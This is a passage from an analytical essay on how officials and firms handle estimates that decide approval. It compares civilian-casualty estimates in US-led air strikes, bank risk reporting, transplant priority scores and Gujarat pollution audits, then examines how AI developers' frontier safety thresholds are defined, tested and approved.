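The label was also doubtful by the military's own standards. Defensiestaf's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), an inquiry into a different strike, defines transients as civilians whose movements nobody foresaw and about whom analysts have no information when they make the estimate. At Yabisat the analysts had ten children on video. This does not prove that anyone chose the label to get the strike approved. The officials had intelligence from a captured Islamic State operative and may have sincerely believed that nobody lived at the plant. Kunda's work on motivated reasoning would predict much the same decision.

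The strike that the Dutch inquiry examined took place seventeen days later, at the University of Mosul. The coalition believed that the Islamic State was using two adjoining buildings as a headquarters. The Dutch expected no collateral damage when their aircraft bombed one of the buildings. The estimate was dated 1 February, seven weeks before the attack. The building had once served the public, but the coalition had classified it as purely military, so nobody inside counted as a civilian.

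The strike very probably killed seven civilians: two men, four women and a child. The inquiry concluded that the building had been used as housing and that the coalition had wrongly treated the two buildings, which were separated by a wall, as one target. The estimate differed from the actual deaths because the classification was wrong and the information was old. The inquiry found no breach of procedure, and according to Just Security, coalition rules allowed more than seven weeks between updating the intelligence and attacking.

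The two militaries still disagree about the outcome. Dutch investigators went to Mosul, interviewed witnesses and relatives, and collected death certificates. They sent their main findings to CENTCOM, but in September 2025 CENTCOM kept its 2017 assessment that the report of civilian deaths was "non-credible". Anyone comparing estimates with outcomes in the American records would therefore count the estimate for this strike as correct.

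Several of these errors depended on how long someone had watched the target. A Dutch officer posted to CENTCOM believed that the coalition required 24 hours of observation, but when the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija asked CENTCOM's representatives, they gave no specific answer. The commission cites a RAND study of the air campaign, which mentions a minimum number of hours of video for each target without giving the figure. Khan found scans for civilians as short as 11 seconds.

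### Mosul in 2017 and Kabul in 2021

On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a house in the Mosul al-Jadida district to stop two snipers who were firing on Iraqi troops. The strike killed at least 103 civilians, the most the military has acknowledged for any strike in that war. Defense Daily reported that planners did not make even a rough casualty estimate.

According to CENTCOM, the strike cell considered the risk to civilians by looking at past reports on the area's population, and it chose a weapon and fuze to limit the damage. The official summary on ReliefWeb states that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi forces knew that civilians were sheltering in the house. It adds that the single guided bomb exploded on the top floor and ignited a large store of explosives that Islamic State fighters had hidden inside.

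If that account is right, a formal estimate might not have saved anyone, because it would have left out the explosives and probably the people inside. The planners' main mistake was thinking they knew who was in the building.

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker whom the military had mistaken for an Islamic State militant carrying explosives. Airwars (2023) published excerpts from the investigation into the strike. The excerpts don't give a casualty estimate, but they show that trees and a courtyard roof had blocked the drone's view, and that observers found it suspicious that Ahmadi loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly". The New York Times later established that he had been loading water, as on any working day. Officials first took the large explosion after the strike as proof that the car had held a bomb, then decided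 that a gas tank had probably caused it.

| Strike | Estimate | Civilians killed | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija, June 2015 | 0 deaths | 70 to 85 or more | The method excludes secondary explosions |
| Yabisat, March 2016 | No civilians present | 21 | Officials classified children as passers-by |
| Mosul university, March 2016 | No collateral damage | 7 | Wrong classification, old information |
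| Mosul al-Jadida, March 2017 | None made | At least 103 | Unseen civilians, hidden explosives |
| Kabul, August 2021 | Not in the published excerpts | 10 | Wrong target |

These are some of the worst known strikes, so they are weak evidence about typical ones. But none of the published accounts of these inquiries describes anyone lowering population figures to get a strike approved, and one might expect at least one to do so if the practice were common.

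### Error or pressure

The manual's footnote attributes most collateral damage to misidentification. The Dutch commission quotes the same sentence from the 2012 edition, so the "recent" feedback it mentions predates the war against the Islamic State. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for the research organisation CNA, attributes about half of incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification.

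These figures are far above the 4% in the military's files on Iraq and Syria. In a dissenting footnote to the 2018 study, Lewis and a colleague warned that such files would undercount misidentification because so few troops were on the ground to discover it. The Times's visits support that warning, though the 17% they found is well below half. The wars may also have differed, since many Afghan strikes supported troops under fire or watching for an ambush.

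If misidentification causes much of the harm, stricter control of casualty estimates would have a limited effect. Lewis and Ilachinski add that in most of the incidents they reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians. That seems to favour honest error, although the file would also show no expected casualties if someone had pushed the estimate down to zero.

Pressure can also cause misidentification. Under a limit of zero, a planner who wants a strike approved has the most to gain from deciding that a building holds only fighters. Confirmation bias comes up repeatedly in Khan's files, and a CENTCOM spokesman accepted that it was "a real concern". This bias can favour strikes even when planners are honest.

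Lewis and Ilachinski also found that some strikes in Afghanistan began as genuine self-defence but continued after the threat had passed, without the approval that an ordinary attack would have needed. Commanders then issued guidance against this, and civilian harm from airstrikes fell. Because this finding comes from a review of many incidents, it makes it more plausible that Talon Anvil used self-defence to avoid an estimate, a claim that rests on a few anonymous witnesses.

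On the public evidence, undetected civilians, mistaken targets and effects left out of the estimate account for far more known deaths than changes to the estimate do. This conclusion is only moderately secure because investigators seldom examined how the estimate had changed before approval.

### A stricter limit in Pakistan

A limit that planners could easily evade would do little to reduce actual deaths. In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tested whether President Obama's "near certainty" standard reduced deaths in Pakistan. They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's record of American drone strikes, which draws on news reports and official statements, and took the midpoint of its lowest and highest casualty figures.

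The study used regression discontinuity in time, which fits one trend line to the months before a policy begins and another to the months after. The gap between the lines at the starting date is the estimated effect, in this case a drop of about 12 civilian deaths a month. The raw figures also show a drop, from about 2.3 civilian deaths per strike before the change to 0.5 after it. The share of the dead who were militants rose from 69% to 95%.

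The counts came mainly from the press, so planners could not have lowered them just by writing lower estimates. The fall in the counts is better evidence than a fall in the estimates would be, although press counts from remote areas are uncertain.

The weakest part of the study is its start date for the standard. Obama announced the standard in May 2013, but Raman and colleagues date it from July 2011. Officials had told them that it came into use 18 to 30 months before the announcement, and a statistical search for breaks in the data supported July 2011. They chose that month partly because deaths fell then, so using it to test whether deaths fell makes the effect look more certain than it is.

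Even so, the statistical support is modest. By the paper's most cautious calculation, a drop of 12 deaths or more would occur about 7% of the time if the policy had no effect. When the window is widened from 22 months to four years on each side, the estimated drop shrinks to 8.5 deaths and the probability rises to 14%. The study finds no sudden break in the results of individual strikes. Its text gives the number of strikes as 351, but its summary table adds up to 430.

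Other changes may also have reduced civilian deaths. The most dangerous militants may already have been dead, and those who remained may have been easier to attack away from civilians. The new standard also required near certainty about the target's identity, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer misidentified targets rather than from the limit on casualties. The study makes it likely that the stricter rules as a whole saved lives, but its estimate of 320 deaths averted is much less certain.

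### The missing rate

No public dataset gives the rate at which people adjust military casualty estimates to get strikes approved, and the rate would not be easy to calculate from the Pentagon's paperwork. Khan found that the assessment forms have no boxes for the factors behind a fatal error, and that the few spaces for causes or lessons are mostly empty or redacted. Strike logs were sometimes wrong, and attachments were missing. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, there is no standard process for checking whether anything has changed between the estimate and the attack.

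To calculate a rate, an auditor would need a random sample of all planned strikes, including those that harmed nobody and those that planners cancelled. For each strike, the auditor would also need every version of the estimate, the inputs and images behind it, and the limit in force that day. An independent analyst could then redo each estimate without knowing the limit or the decision. The auditor would count the strikes where a changed input brought the estimate under the limit but the independent analyst's figure was above it. If these made up 5% of strikes, a sample of 400 would measure the rate to within about two percentage points.

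Even then, a case could reflect an honest disagreement, so the auditor would also have to check whether analysts erred as often in the other direction.

Much of this material should exist. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija describes how American intelligence agencies vote on each proposed target and record their votes and comments in the target's electronic folder. The casualty assessments draw on similar files, which include the estimate, the steps taken to reduce harm, video, and chat logs. Urgent strikes may have no written estimate to redo, so the auditor would have to count how often commanders claimed self-defence and check whether the threat was real.

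## Counts and experiments from civilian gates

For some civilian gates, researchers have the independent second estimates and reliable records of harm that are missing for air strikes. A second inspector can sample the smoke from a factory chimney, and a bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts.

### Loans and the banks' own default estimates

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so they can absorb losses. Regulators have traditionally used tables to set how much capital each type of loan needs. The international rules known as Basel II also let a bank use its own model to estimate the probability that each borrower will default. A lower estimate means the bank needs less capital.

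Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted loans. Loans of €100 million with a weight of 100% require €8 million. If the bank's model gives a weight of 60%, they require only €4.8 million, and the bank can use the other €3.2 million to support new loans. The estimate therefore decides how much the bank may lend with its capital. Unlike a planner facing a cut-off for civilian casualties, the bank gains from every reduction in the estimate, so there is no reason to expect estimates to bunch at any particular value. Researchers therefore have to compare the estimates with actual defaults or with other banks' estimates.

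Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) made the first comparison in *The limits of model-based regulation*, using records of individual German loans. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. A bank that expected 20 defaults among 1,000 loans would have had 25 to 30.

Defaults cluster in bad years, so even a model built in good faith on data from good years will predict too few of them in a bad one. But German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so some loans were still under the old tables after others had moved to the model-based approach. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than the others, although their risk weights were much lower. A recession alone would not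 explain this, since it would affect both groups.

These loans also carried higher interest rates. If loan officers charged more because they saw more risk, the bank knew about risk that its reported estimate left out. The published version adds that banks with more to gain under-reported more, which is hard to explain as honest error. The main weakness of this evidence is that loans were not assigned to the two approaches at random. Banks may have moved the portfolios where a model would save them the most capital, or started lending to riskier customers whose risk the model happened to miss. In the second case, banks would have changed their lending to suit the model, much as Campbell's law predicts.

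Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan, and each bank separately estimates the chance that the company will default. Since the borrower is the same, the estimates should be similar. In *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, Plosser and Santos compared these estimates and found that the difference between banks could reach 1 percentage point across a portfolio. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reports that banks with less capital gave lower estimates of risk.

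A badly run bank might have both little capital and a poor model. Plosser and Santos allowed for this by comparing each bank with itself at different times, and the pattern remained. It was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. The shading model would predict this, because a large loan offers a bigger saving and a borrower who is hard to assess gives the bank more room to argue. The weaker banks' estimates were also less closely related to the price of the loan, which suggests they contained less information about the borrower.

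Comparing banks within a syndicate shows only which ones estimate a lower risk than their partners. If all the banks understated the risk by the same amount, the comparison would show no difference between them.

### Trading losses that exceed the estimate

Banks also estimate the risk on the securities and derivatives they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk (VaR), a loss the bank expects to exceed only rarely. A bank with a 99% daily VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Regulators call such a day an exception.

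*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studies rules that set a bank's capital for trading risk at a multiple of its ten-day VaR. The multiple is normally 3, but it rises with the number of exceptions in the past year and reaches 4 at ten exceptions. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the Green zone, one with five to nine is in the Yellow zone, and one with ten or more is in the Red zone.

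A bank that underreports its VaR can be penalized and still need no more capital than if it had reported honestly. Suppose its true VaR is $100 million, so honest reporting requires $300 million of capital. If it reports $75 million, it needs only $225 million at first. If its losses followed a bell curve, it could then expect about ten exceptions a year instead of two or three, which would put it in the Red zone. There the multiplier rises from three to four, so the bank needs $300 million. It needs more only if the regulator also makes it correct the model, which raises the requirement to $400 million. By then, raising money may be easier.

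Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, slightly fewer than the 0.63 that an accurate 99% VaR should produce in 63 trading days. But the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards, so the estimates were too high before and after the crisis and far too low during it.

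A sharp rise in market volatility would cause more exceptions at honest banks too, so the study compared each bank with itself over time and removed effects shared by all the banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. If trading losses followed a bell curve, an increase from 0.63 exceptions to 1.80 would correspond to a VaR reported about 18% too low. Real trading losses include more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the understatement was probably larger.

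Some banks may simply have been less prepared for the crisis, so that they lost equity and their models failed at the same time. Begley and colleagues addressed this objection by comparing banks on either side of the Green zone's edge. A bank with four exceptions wants to avoid a fifth, which would bring a higher multiple and closer scrutiny. A bank with five already faces most of those consequences. Its model is unlikely to be much worse than that of a bank with four, yet banks just over the edge had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. This makes the incentive a more likely explanation than bad luck, though exceptions may cluster for other reasons. It also suggests a fault in the gate, since a bank that has crossed the threshold has less reason to be careful.

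The study also contains a clue to the method. A bank's VaR should rise after volatile markets, but it rose less when the bank was short of equity. This is what we would expect if the bank had used its discretion over the volatility figures in its model.

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied how banks choose their risk models. Banks may choose how to simulate losses, how long a holding period to assume and how much past data to use, and each choice goes with systematic differences in the reported risk. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used the less conservative simulation method reported less risk to the regulator but ran more of it. Every bank may be following an approved procedure correctly, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

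### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan Chase made such a change of method while it was breaking a limit. The bank's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which later lost about $6.2 billion in the London Whale affair. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the events in its 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

In January 2012 the office's trades pushed it over its own VaR limit and the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The office then switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million on 27 January to $66 million on 30 January, the next working day. The breach ended, and the traders used the new room under the limit to add to their positions.

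The bank's analysts thought the old model overstated the risk, and they had begun work on a replacement the previous year, before the breach. But the Senate investigators found that the bank had adopted the new model in a hurry, without the regulatory approval it should have obtained. The new model relied on staff entering data by hand and contained errors in its formulas. In May the bank withdrew it and went back to the old one.

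Even if the new model had been correct, the limit might have needed to change. Suppose managers set the limit at $125 million because the old model gives about $100 million for the amount of risk they want to allow. If a new model gives $50 million for the same positions, keeping the limit at $125 million permits about twice as much risk as before, even though nobody voted to allow more. A bank that wanted only a more accurate estimate would recalculate the limit when it changed models.

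### Patients on a waiting list

The banks that under-reported risk stood to save money. The estimate on a transplant list measures need instead of harm, so the pressure is to raise it, and a doctor who exaggerates a patient's illness may be trying to save that patient's life.

In 2006 Germany began allocating livers by the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), as *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* describes. The score predicts how likely a patient is to die without a transplant, and patients with higher scores generally receive offers first. It uses three blood tests, where ln is the natural logarithm and INR measures how slowly the blood clots:

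MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

High creatinine is a sign of poor kidney function. Dialysis lowers it artificially, so the rules assign the maximum value of 4 to a patient who has had dialysis twice in the past week. A patient with a creatinine of 1, a bilirubin of 4 and an INR of 1.5 has a score of 16. If a doctor records dialysis, the score rises to 29 with no change in the blood tests. Like the decision that a building is shielded, this single entry has a very large effect, and it does not make scores cluster beside a threshold.

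*Volume and outcome relation in German liver transplant centers* reports that in 2012 several German centres were found to have made patients appear more urgent than they were. Some had reported dialysis that never took place. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* says that doctors falsified data "in a few cases". The misconduct occurred at several of Germany's 24 liver transplant centres, so it was not confined to one surgeon, but these descriptions don't include the share of patients whose data were falsified.

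The average score won't supply one either. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, the average score at transplant rose from 15.8 to 20.1 between 2005 and 2012. Inflated scores could explain the rise, but so could the new rule, which was meant to give livers to the sickest patients first. The hospital's transplants fell from 139 a year to 68 over the same period, so patients may also have become sicker while they waited. Five-year survival fell from 79.9% to 60.3%, which suggests that many patients really were sicker. Germany was also using a larger share of its available donors than neighbouring countries, perhaps including some with poorer livers.

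A doctor who enters a false dialysis session knows the patient it helps. The patient overtaken on the waiting list is usually at another hospital, and the doctor will never learn their name. This may make the falsification feel harmless, although the number of livers stays the same. There were also selfish motives, since some people wanted to close the smaller German centres and concentrate transplants in the larger ones, which gave a centre a reason to want more operations. It is impossible to tell from the records whether a doctor acted for this reason or out of compassion, because both lead to the same entry.

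The scandal may have damaged trust less than it seemed. Many people blamed it for the fall in organ donation, by a third, between 2010 and 2017, but public support for donation stayed high, and the number of people carrying donor cards nearly doubled over a decade.

For American heart transplant patients, the paperwork can be entirely accurate. The United States ranks them partly by the treatment they are receiving, on the assumption that doctors give the sickest people the most intensive treatments. In October 2018 it replaced three priority levels with six. A patient with a balloon pump, a device placed in the main artery to help the heart, could qualify for the second-highest level, while many patients on drugs that strengthen the heartbeat ranked lower.

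*Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared about 1,600 patients listed in the months before the change with a similar number listed in the same season a year later. The share with balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points, while the share on low doses of the drugs fell by 18. Requests for an exception, in which doctors argue that a patient deserves a higher priority than the criteria give, rose by 12 points. The share of patients at the second-highest level was 14 points higher than the earlier group's condition would have predicted.

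The patients really had the pumps, so an auditor would find that the records were accurate. But having a pump had become a weaker sign that a patient urgently needed a heart. Pumps can also cause bleeding and other complications, so some patients may have taken on a medical risk for a better place in the queue. Some of the change may have been good medicine, however. The new rules reflected a view about which patients were in most danger, and doctors may have begun to treat those patients earlier. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to know how doctors would have treated the same patients if treatment had no effect on priority.

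### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required certain highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant over the limit may be fined or ordered to close.

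The regulator thought the audit reports were too unreliable to use and hardly read them, even though the rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, each team could audit at most fifteen plants a year, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

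Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement in four ways for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
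3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual arrangement. The auditors there had no warning, and the repeat readings didn't affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with an independent team's readings from the same chimney or outlet for both groups of plants.

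The readings for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, show the difference most clearly. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Readings of suspended particles | Reported by auditors | Found by backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement: within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Usual arrangement: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed arrangement: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

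The auditors' figures alone could have an innocent explanation. Plants might have cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, like planners who redesign a strike until its estimate is 29. Or the government might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the backchecks would also have clustered just under the limit, and they didn't.

The auditors hid violations of every size, whereas the analysts in the shading model shade estimates only for strikes slightly above the limit. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the backchecks found. Both patterns probably arose because many auditors never took a reading. An auditor who invents a number has no reason to charge more for a very dirty plant, and a figure just under the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

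Under the usual arrangement, 56% of backcheck readings across all pollutants were within the limit, while auditors reported about 85%. The difference of 29 percentage points is the study's measure of false compliance. Assuming that auditors rarely reported a clean plant as dirty, they concealed about two-thirds of the violations, since 44% of readings were really over the limit.

Under the reformed arrangement, the gap fell from 29 points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and over the two years these firms reported fewer compliant readings at the reformed plants than at the others. So the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

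### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual arrangement account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them, because those plants had long records of violations and their other readings were high too.

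The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, most of which stayed above the limit. This may be because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator's records show that it threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

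The regulator mostly punished plants far above the official threshold, but the threshold still shaped the auditors' reports. At other gates, a cluster of values under a limit can therefore show where people think it is safest to report, but not how large the consequences would be if they reported slightly more.

The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these numbers tentative. The cleanup cost includes only equipment, and the value of cleaner water is uncertain.

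### What the experiment can separate

The experiment shows that the four changes worked in combination, but not how much each contributed, because every reformed plant had the first three from the start. With 473 plants, the researchers thought that testing each change separately would give results too imprecise to use. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who was paid more but faced no backchecks could go on inventing readings, and one who faced backchecks but still needed the plant's business would have reason to remain lenient.

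Accuracy pay is a partial exception, because it began a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay started. The other plants showed no similar jump. This is good evidence that the pay mattered, but because the researchers didn't assign the pay at random, it depends on nothing else having changed for the reformed plants at that time.

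The evidence for the backchecks is weaker. At plants under the usual arrangement, auditors reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently been backchecked, probably because they realized that someone might check their other work. A few unannounced visits may therefore also improve reports on plants that are not visited.

The measurement of the gap has some weaknesses. About three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been among them. The sample for the late backchecks under the usual arrangement wasn't fully random, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new arrangement. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming, so part of the gap may come from plants running their filters that day. But that seems unlikely to explain why auditors reported nearly three-quarters of particle readings within one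 narrow band.

The trial was also short, at two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. A plant that can no longer choose its auditor could still offer bribes.

### The measured rates side by side

| Study or case | What the figure counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Behn and colleagues, German bank loans | Actual default rate minus the rate banks predicted | 0.5 to 1 percentage points |
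| Plosser and Santos, shared loans | Difference between banks' default estimates across a portfolio | Up to 1 percentage point |
| Begley and colleagues, bank trading | Extra days per quarter with losses beyond the VaR, after a one-standard-deviation fall in equity | 1.17 days |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Fall in one office's reported VaR when it changed its model | 50% |
| German liver centres | Centres that made patients look more urgent | Several of 24 |
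| Parker and colleagues, American heart patients | Patients at the second-highest priority beyond the expected share | 14 percentage points |
| Duflo and colleagues, usual audits | Readings reported within the limit minus readings found within it | 29 percentage points |
| Duflo and colleagues, reformed audits | The same | About 5 percentage points |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because one is a number of days, another is a number of hospitals, and even the percentages have different denominators. In Gujarat, for example, the same false reports amount to 29% of all readings or about 65% of the violations. If nearly every plant had been clean, auditors could have hidden every violation and still produced only a small gap across all readings.

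Only the Gujarat figures come close to counting how often a false number let something pass. The loan studies measure how far estimates were off, and a small average error could mean that every estimate was shaded slightly or that a few were shaded heavily. The heart study counts a change in behaviour, some of which may have been proper treatment. None of the figures comes from gates chosen at random. Researchers went to Gujarat knowing that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the audits were unreliable, and the German and JPMorgan cases came to light as scandals.

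Applying the Gujarat rate to air strikes would be a mistake. An auditor there competed for the plant's business and could save money by not measuring anything. A military analyst draws a salary, works under a certified supervisor and may know that a general will approve the strike anyway, all of which suggest less falsification. But the analyst also works in secret, and nobody returns a couple of weeks later to repeat the estimate, which suggest more falsification. The Indian data can't show which effect is larger.

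A second reading is also much easier to get at a factory, because the plant is usually still running. After a strike, the building and the people who were in it may be gone, so a reviewer has to work from old video. Assessors can in principle repeat a test on an AI model, although outsiders need the developer's permission. But the test measures what the model can do, whereas a false reading in Gujarat concerned pollution that was already leaving the plant. The rate at which auditors misreport existing emissions is therefore weak evidence of how often a developer would misjudge harm that may never occur.

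## What AI developers' thresholds say and who applies them

AI developers set their own limits and arrange their own tests, whereas in Gujarat the state set the pollution limits and a court required the audits. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers that have published frontier safety frameworks.

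### The texts in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its central table lists capability thresholds, what the company plans to do at each, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

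OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it was still applying the 2025 text in September, when it judged that its Astra model met the Critical level for cyberattacks (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

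Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses thresholds called "critical capability levels". To set one, Google DeepMind works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need.

Nearly all these thresholds are described in words, without numbers. One of the few exceptions is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross if the pace of AI progress doubles. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic must still judge whether it is "plausible" that automation caused much of the change.

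### A biological weapons threshold, from text to release

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to do work on new weapons, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

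According to footnotes in Anthropic's policy, the harm would be at least comparable to COVID-19, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the "small number" of specialists might be hundreds, but none of these figures is a test score. Anthropic revised the CB-2 wording in May 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new wording covers only models that replace scarce experts and ignores other ways a model could help.

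The wording also rests on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) question how much hands-on know-how matters. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses. They warn that safety assessments based on this assumption may be falsely reassuring. Building a bomb is probably easier than making a new pathogen, so the work on viruses is more relevant.

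The policy doesn't list the tests for either threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached one, so its staff choose them as they go. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, along with expert probing, virology tasks and attempts to evade DNA order screening. An outside group, MCNAIR, reviewed the CB-2 decision on the later Claude Mythos 5.1. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for that threshold was an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced in May.

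Someone then has to judge whether the results cross a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, partly because it shared several weaknesses that the company had "considered disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. Treating such weaknesses as disqualifying may be sound, but it makes the higher threshold hard to cross. Suppose a weapons project has four difficult stages, and a model matches a world expert at three of them. An assessor could say that the model doesn't replace scarce expertise because the team still needs a specialist for the fourth stage, even though it now has to recruit one specialist instead of four.

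A model can therefore be dangerous without reaching CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, though it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

Once a model reaches CB-1, the company plans to block dangerous requests with filters, exempt vetted users from them, reward people who find ways around them, and protect the model from theft. At CB-2 it would extend these protections to more kinds of request and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. The much stricter recommendation for the industry is that even a well-funded attacker should be unlikely to get past the filters reliably or to do catastrophic harm with a stolen model.

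Anthropic has already given Opus 5.5 and some earlier models an expanded set of biological safeguards. A CB-2 verdict might therefore change less than expected, which would give the company less reason to avoid one. Wider filters do have a commercial cost, because they also block legitimate biologists. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company now sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has the filters on, and biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos.

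A safeguard in the policy may also not be running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its risk report, as its policy requires for noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. The danger was probably limited because contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but an assessor who assumed the filters were on everywhere would have underestimated the risk.

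### Who signs, and who can object

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models. The policy sets out the steps.

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases.
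4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors.

When Anthropic releases a new model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis only if it decides that the model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. This classification determines how much scrutiny follows, as it does when a military decides whether a strike counts as self-defence.

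The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This rule is the closest thing in the policy to the military cut-off value because it sends a decision to a higher authority, though it depends on the kind of argument the executives use rather than on how much harm they expect.

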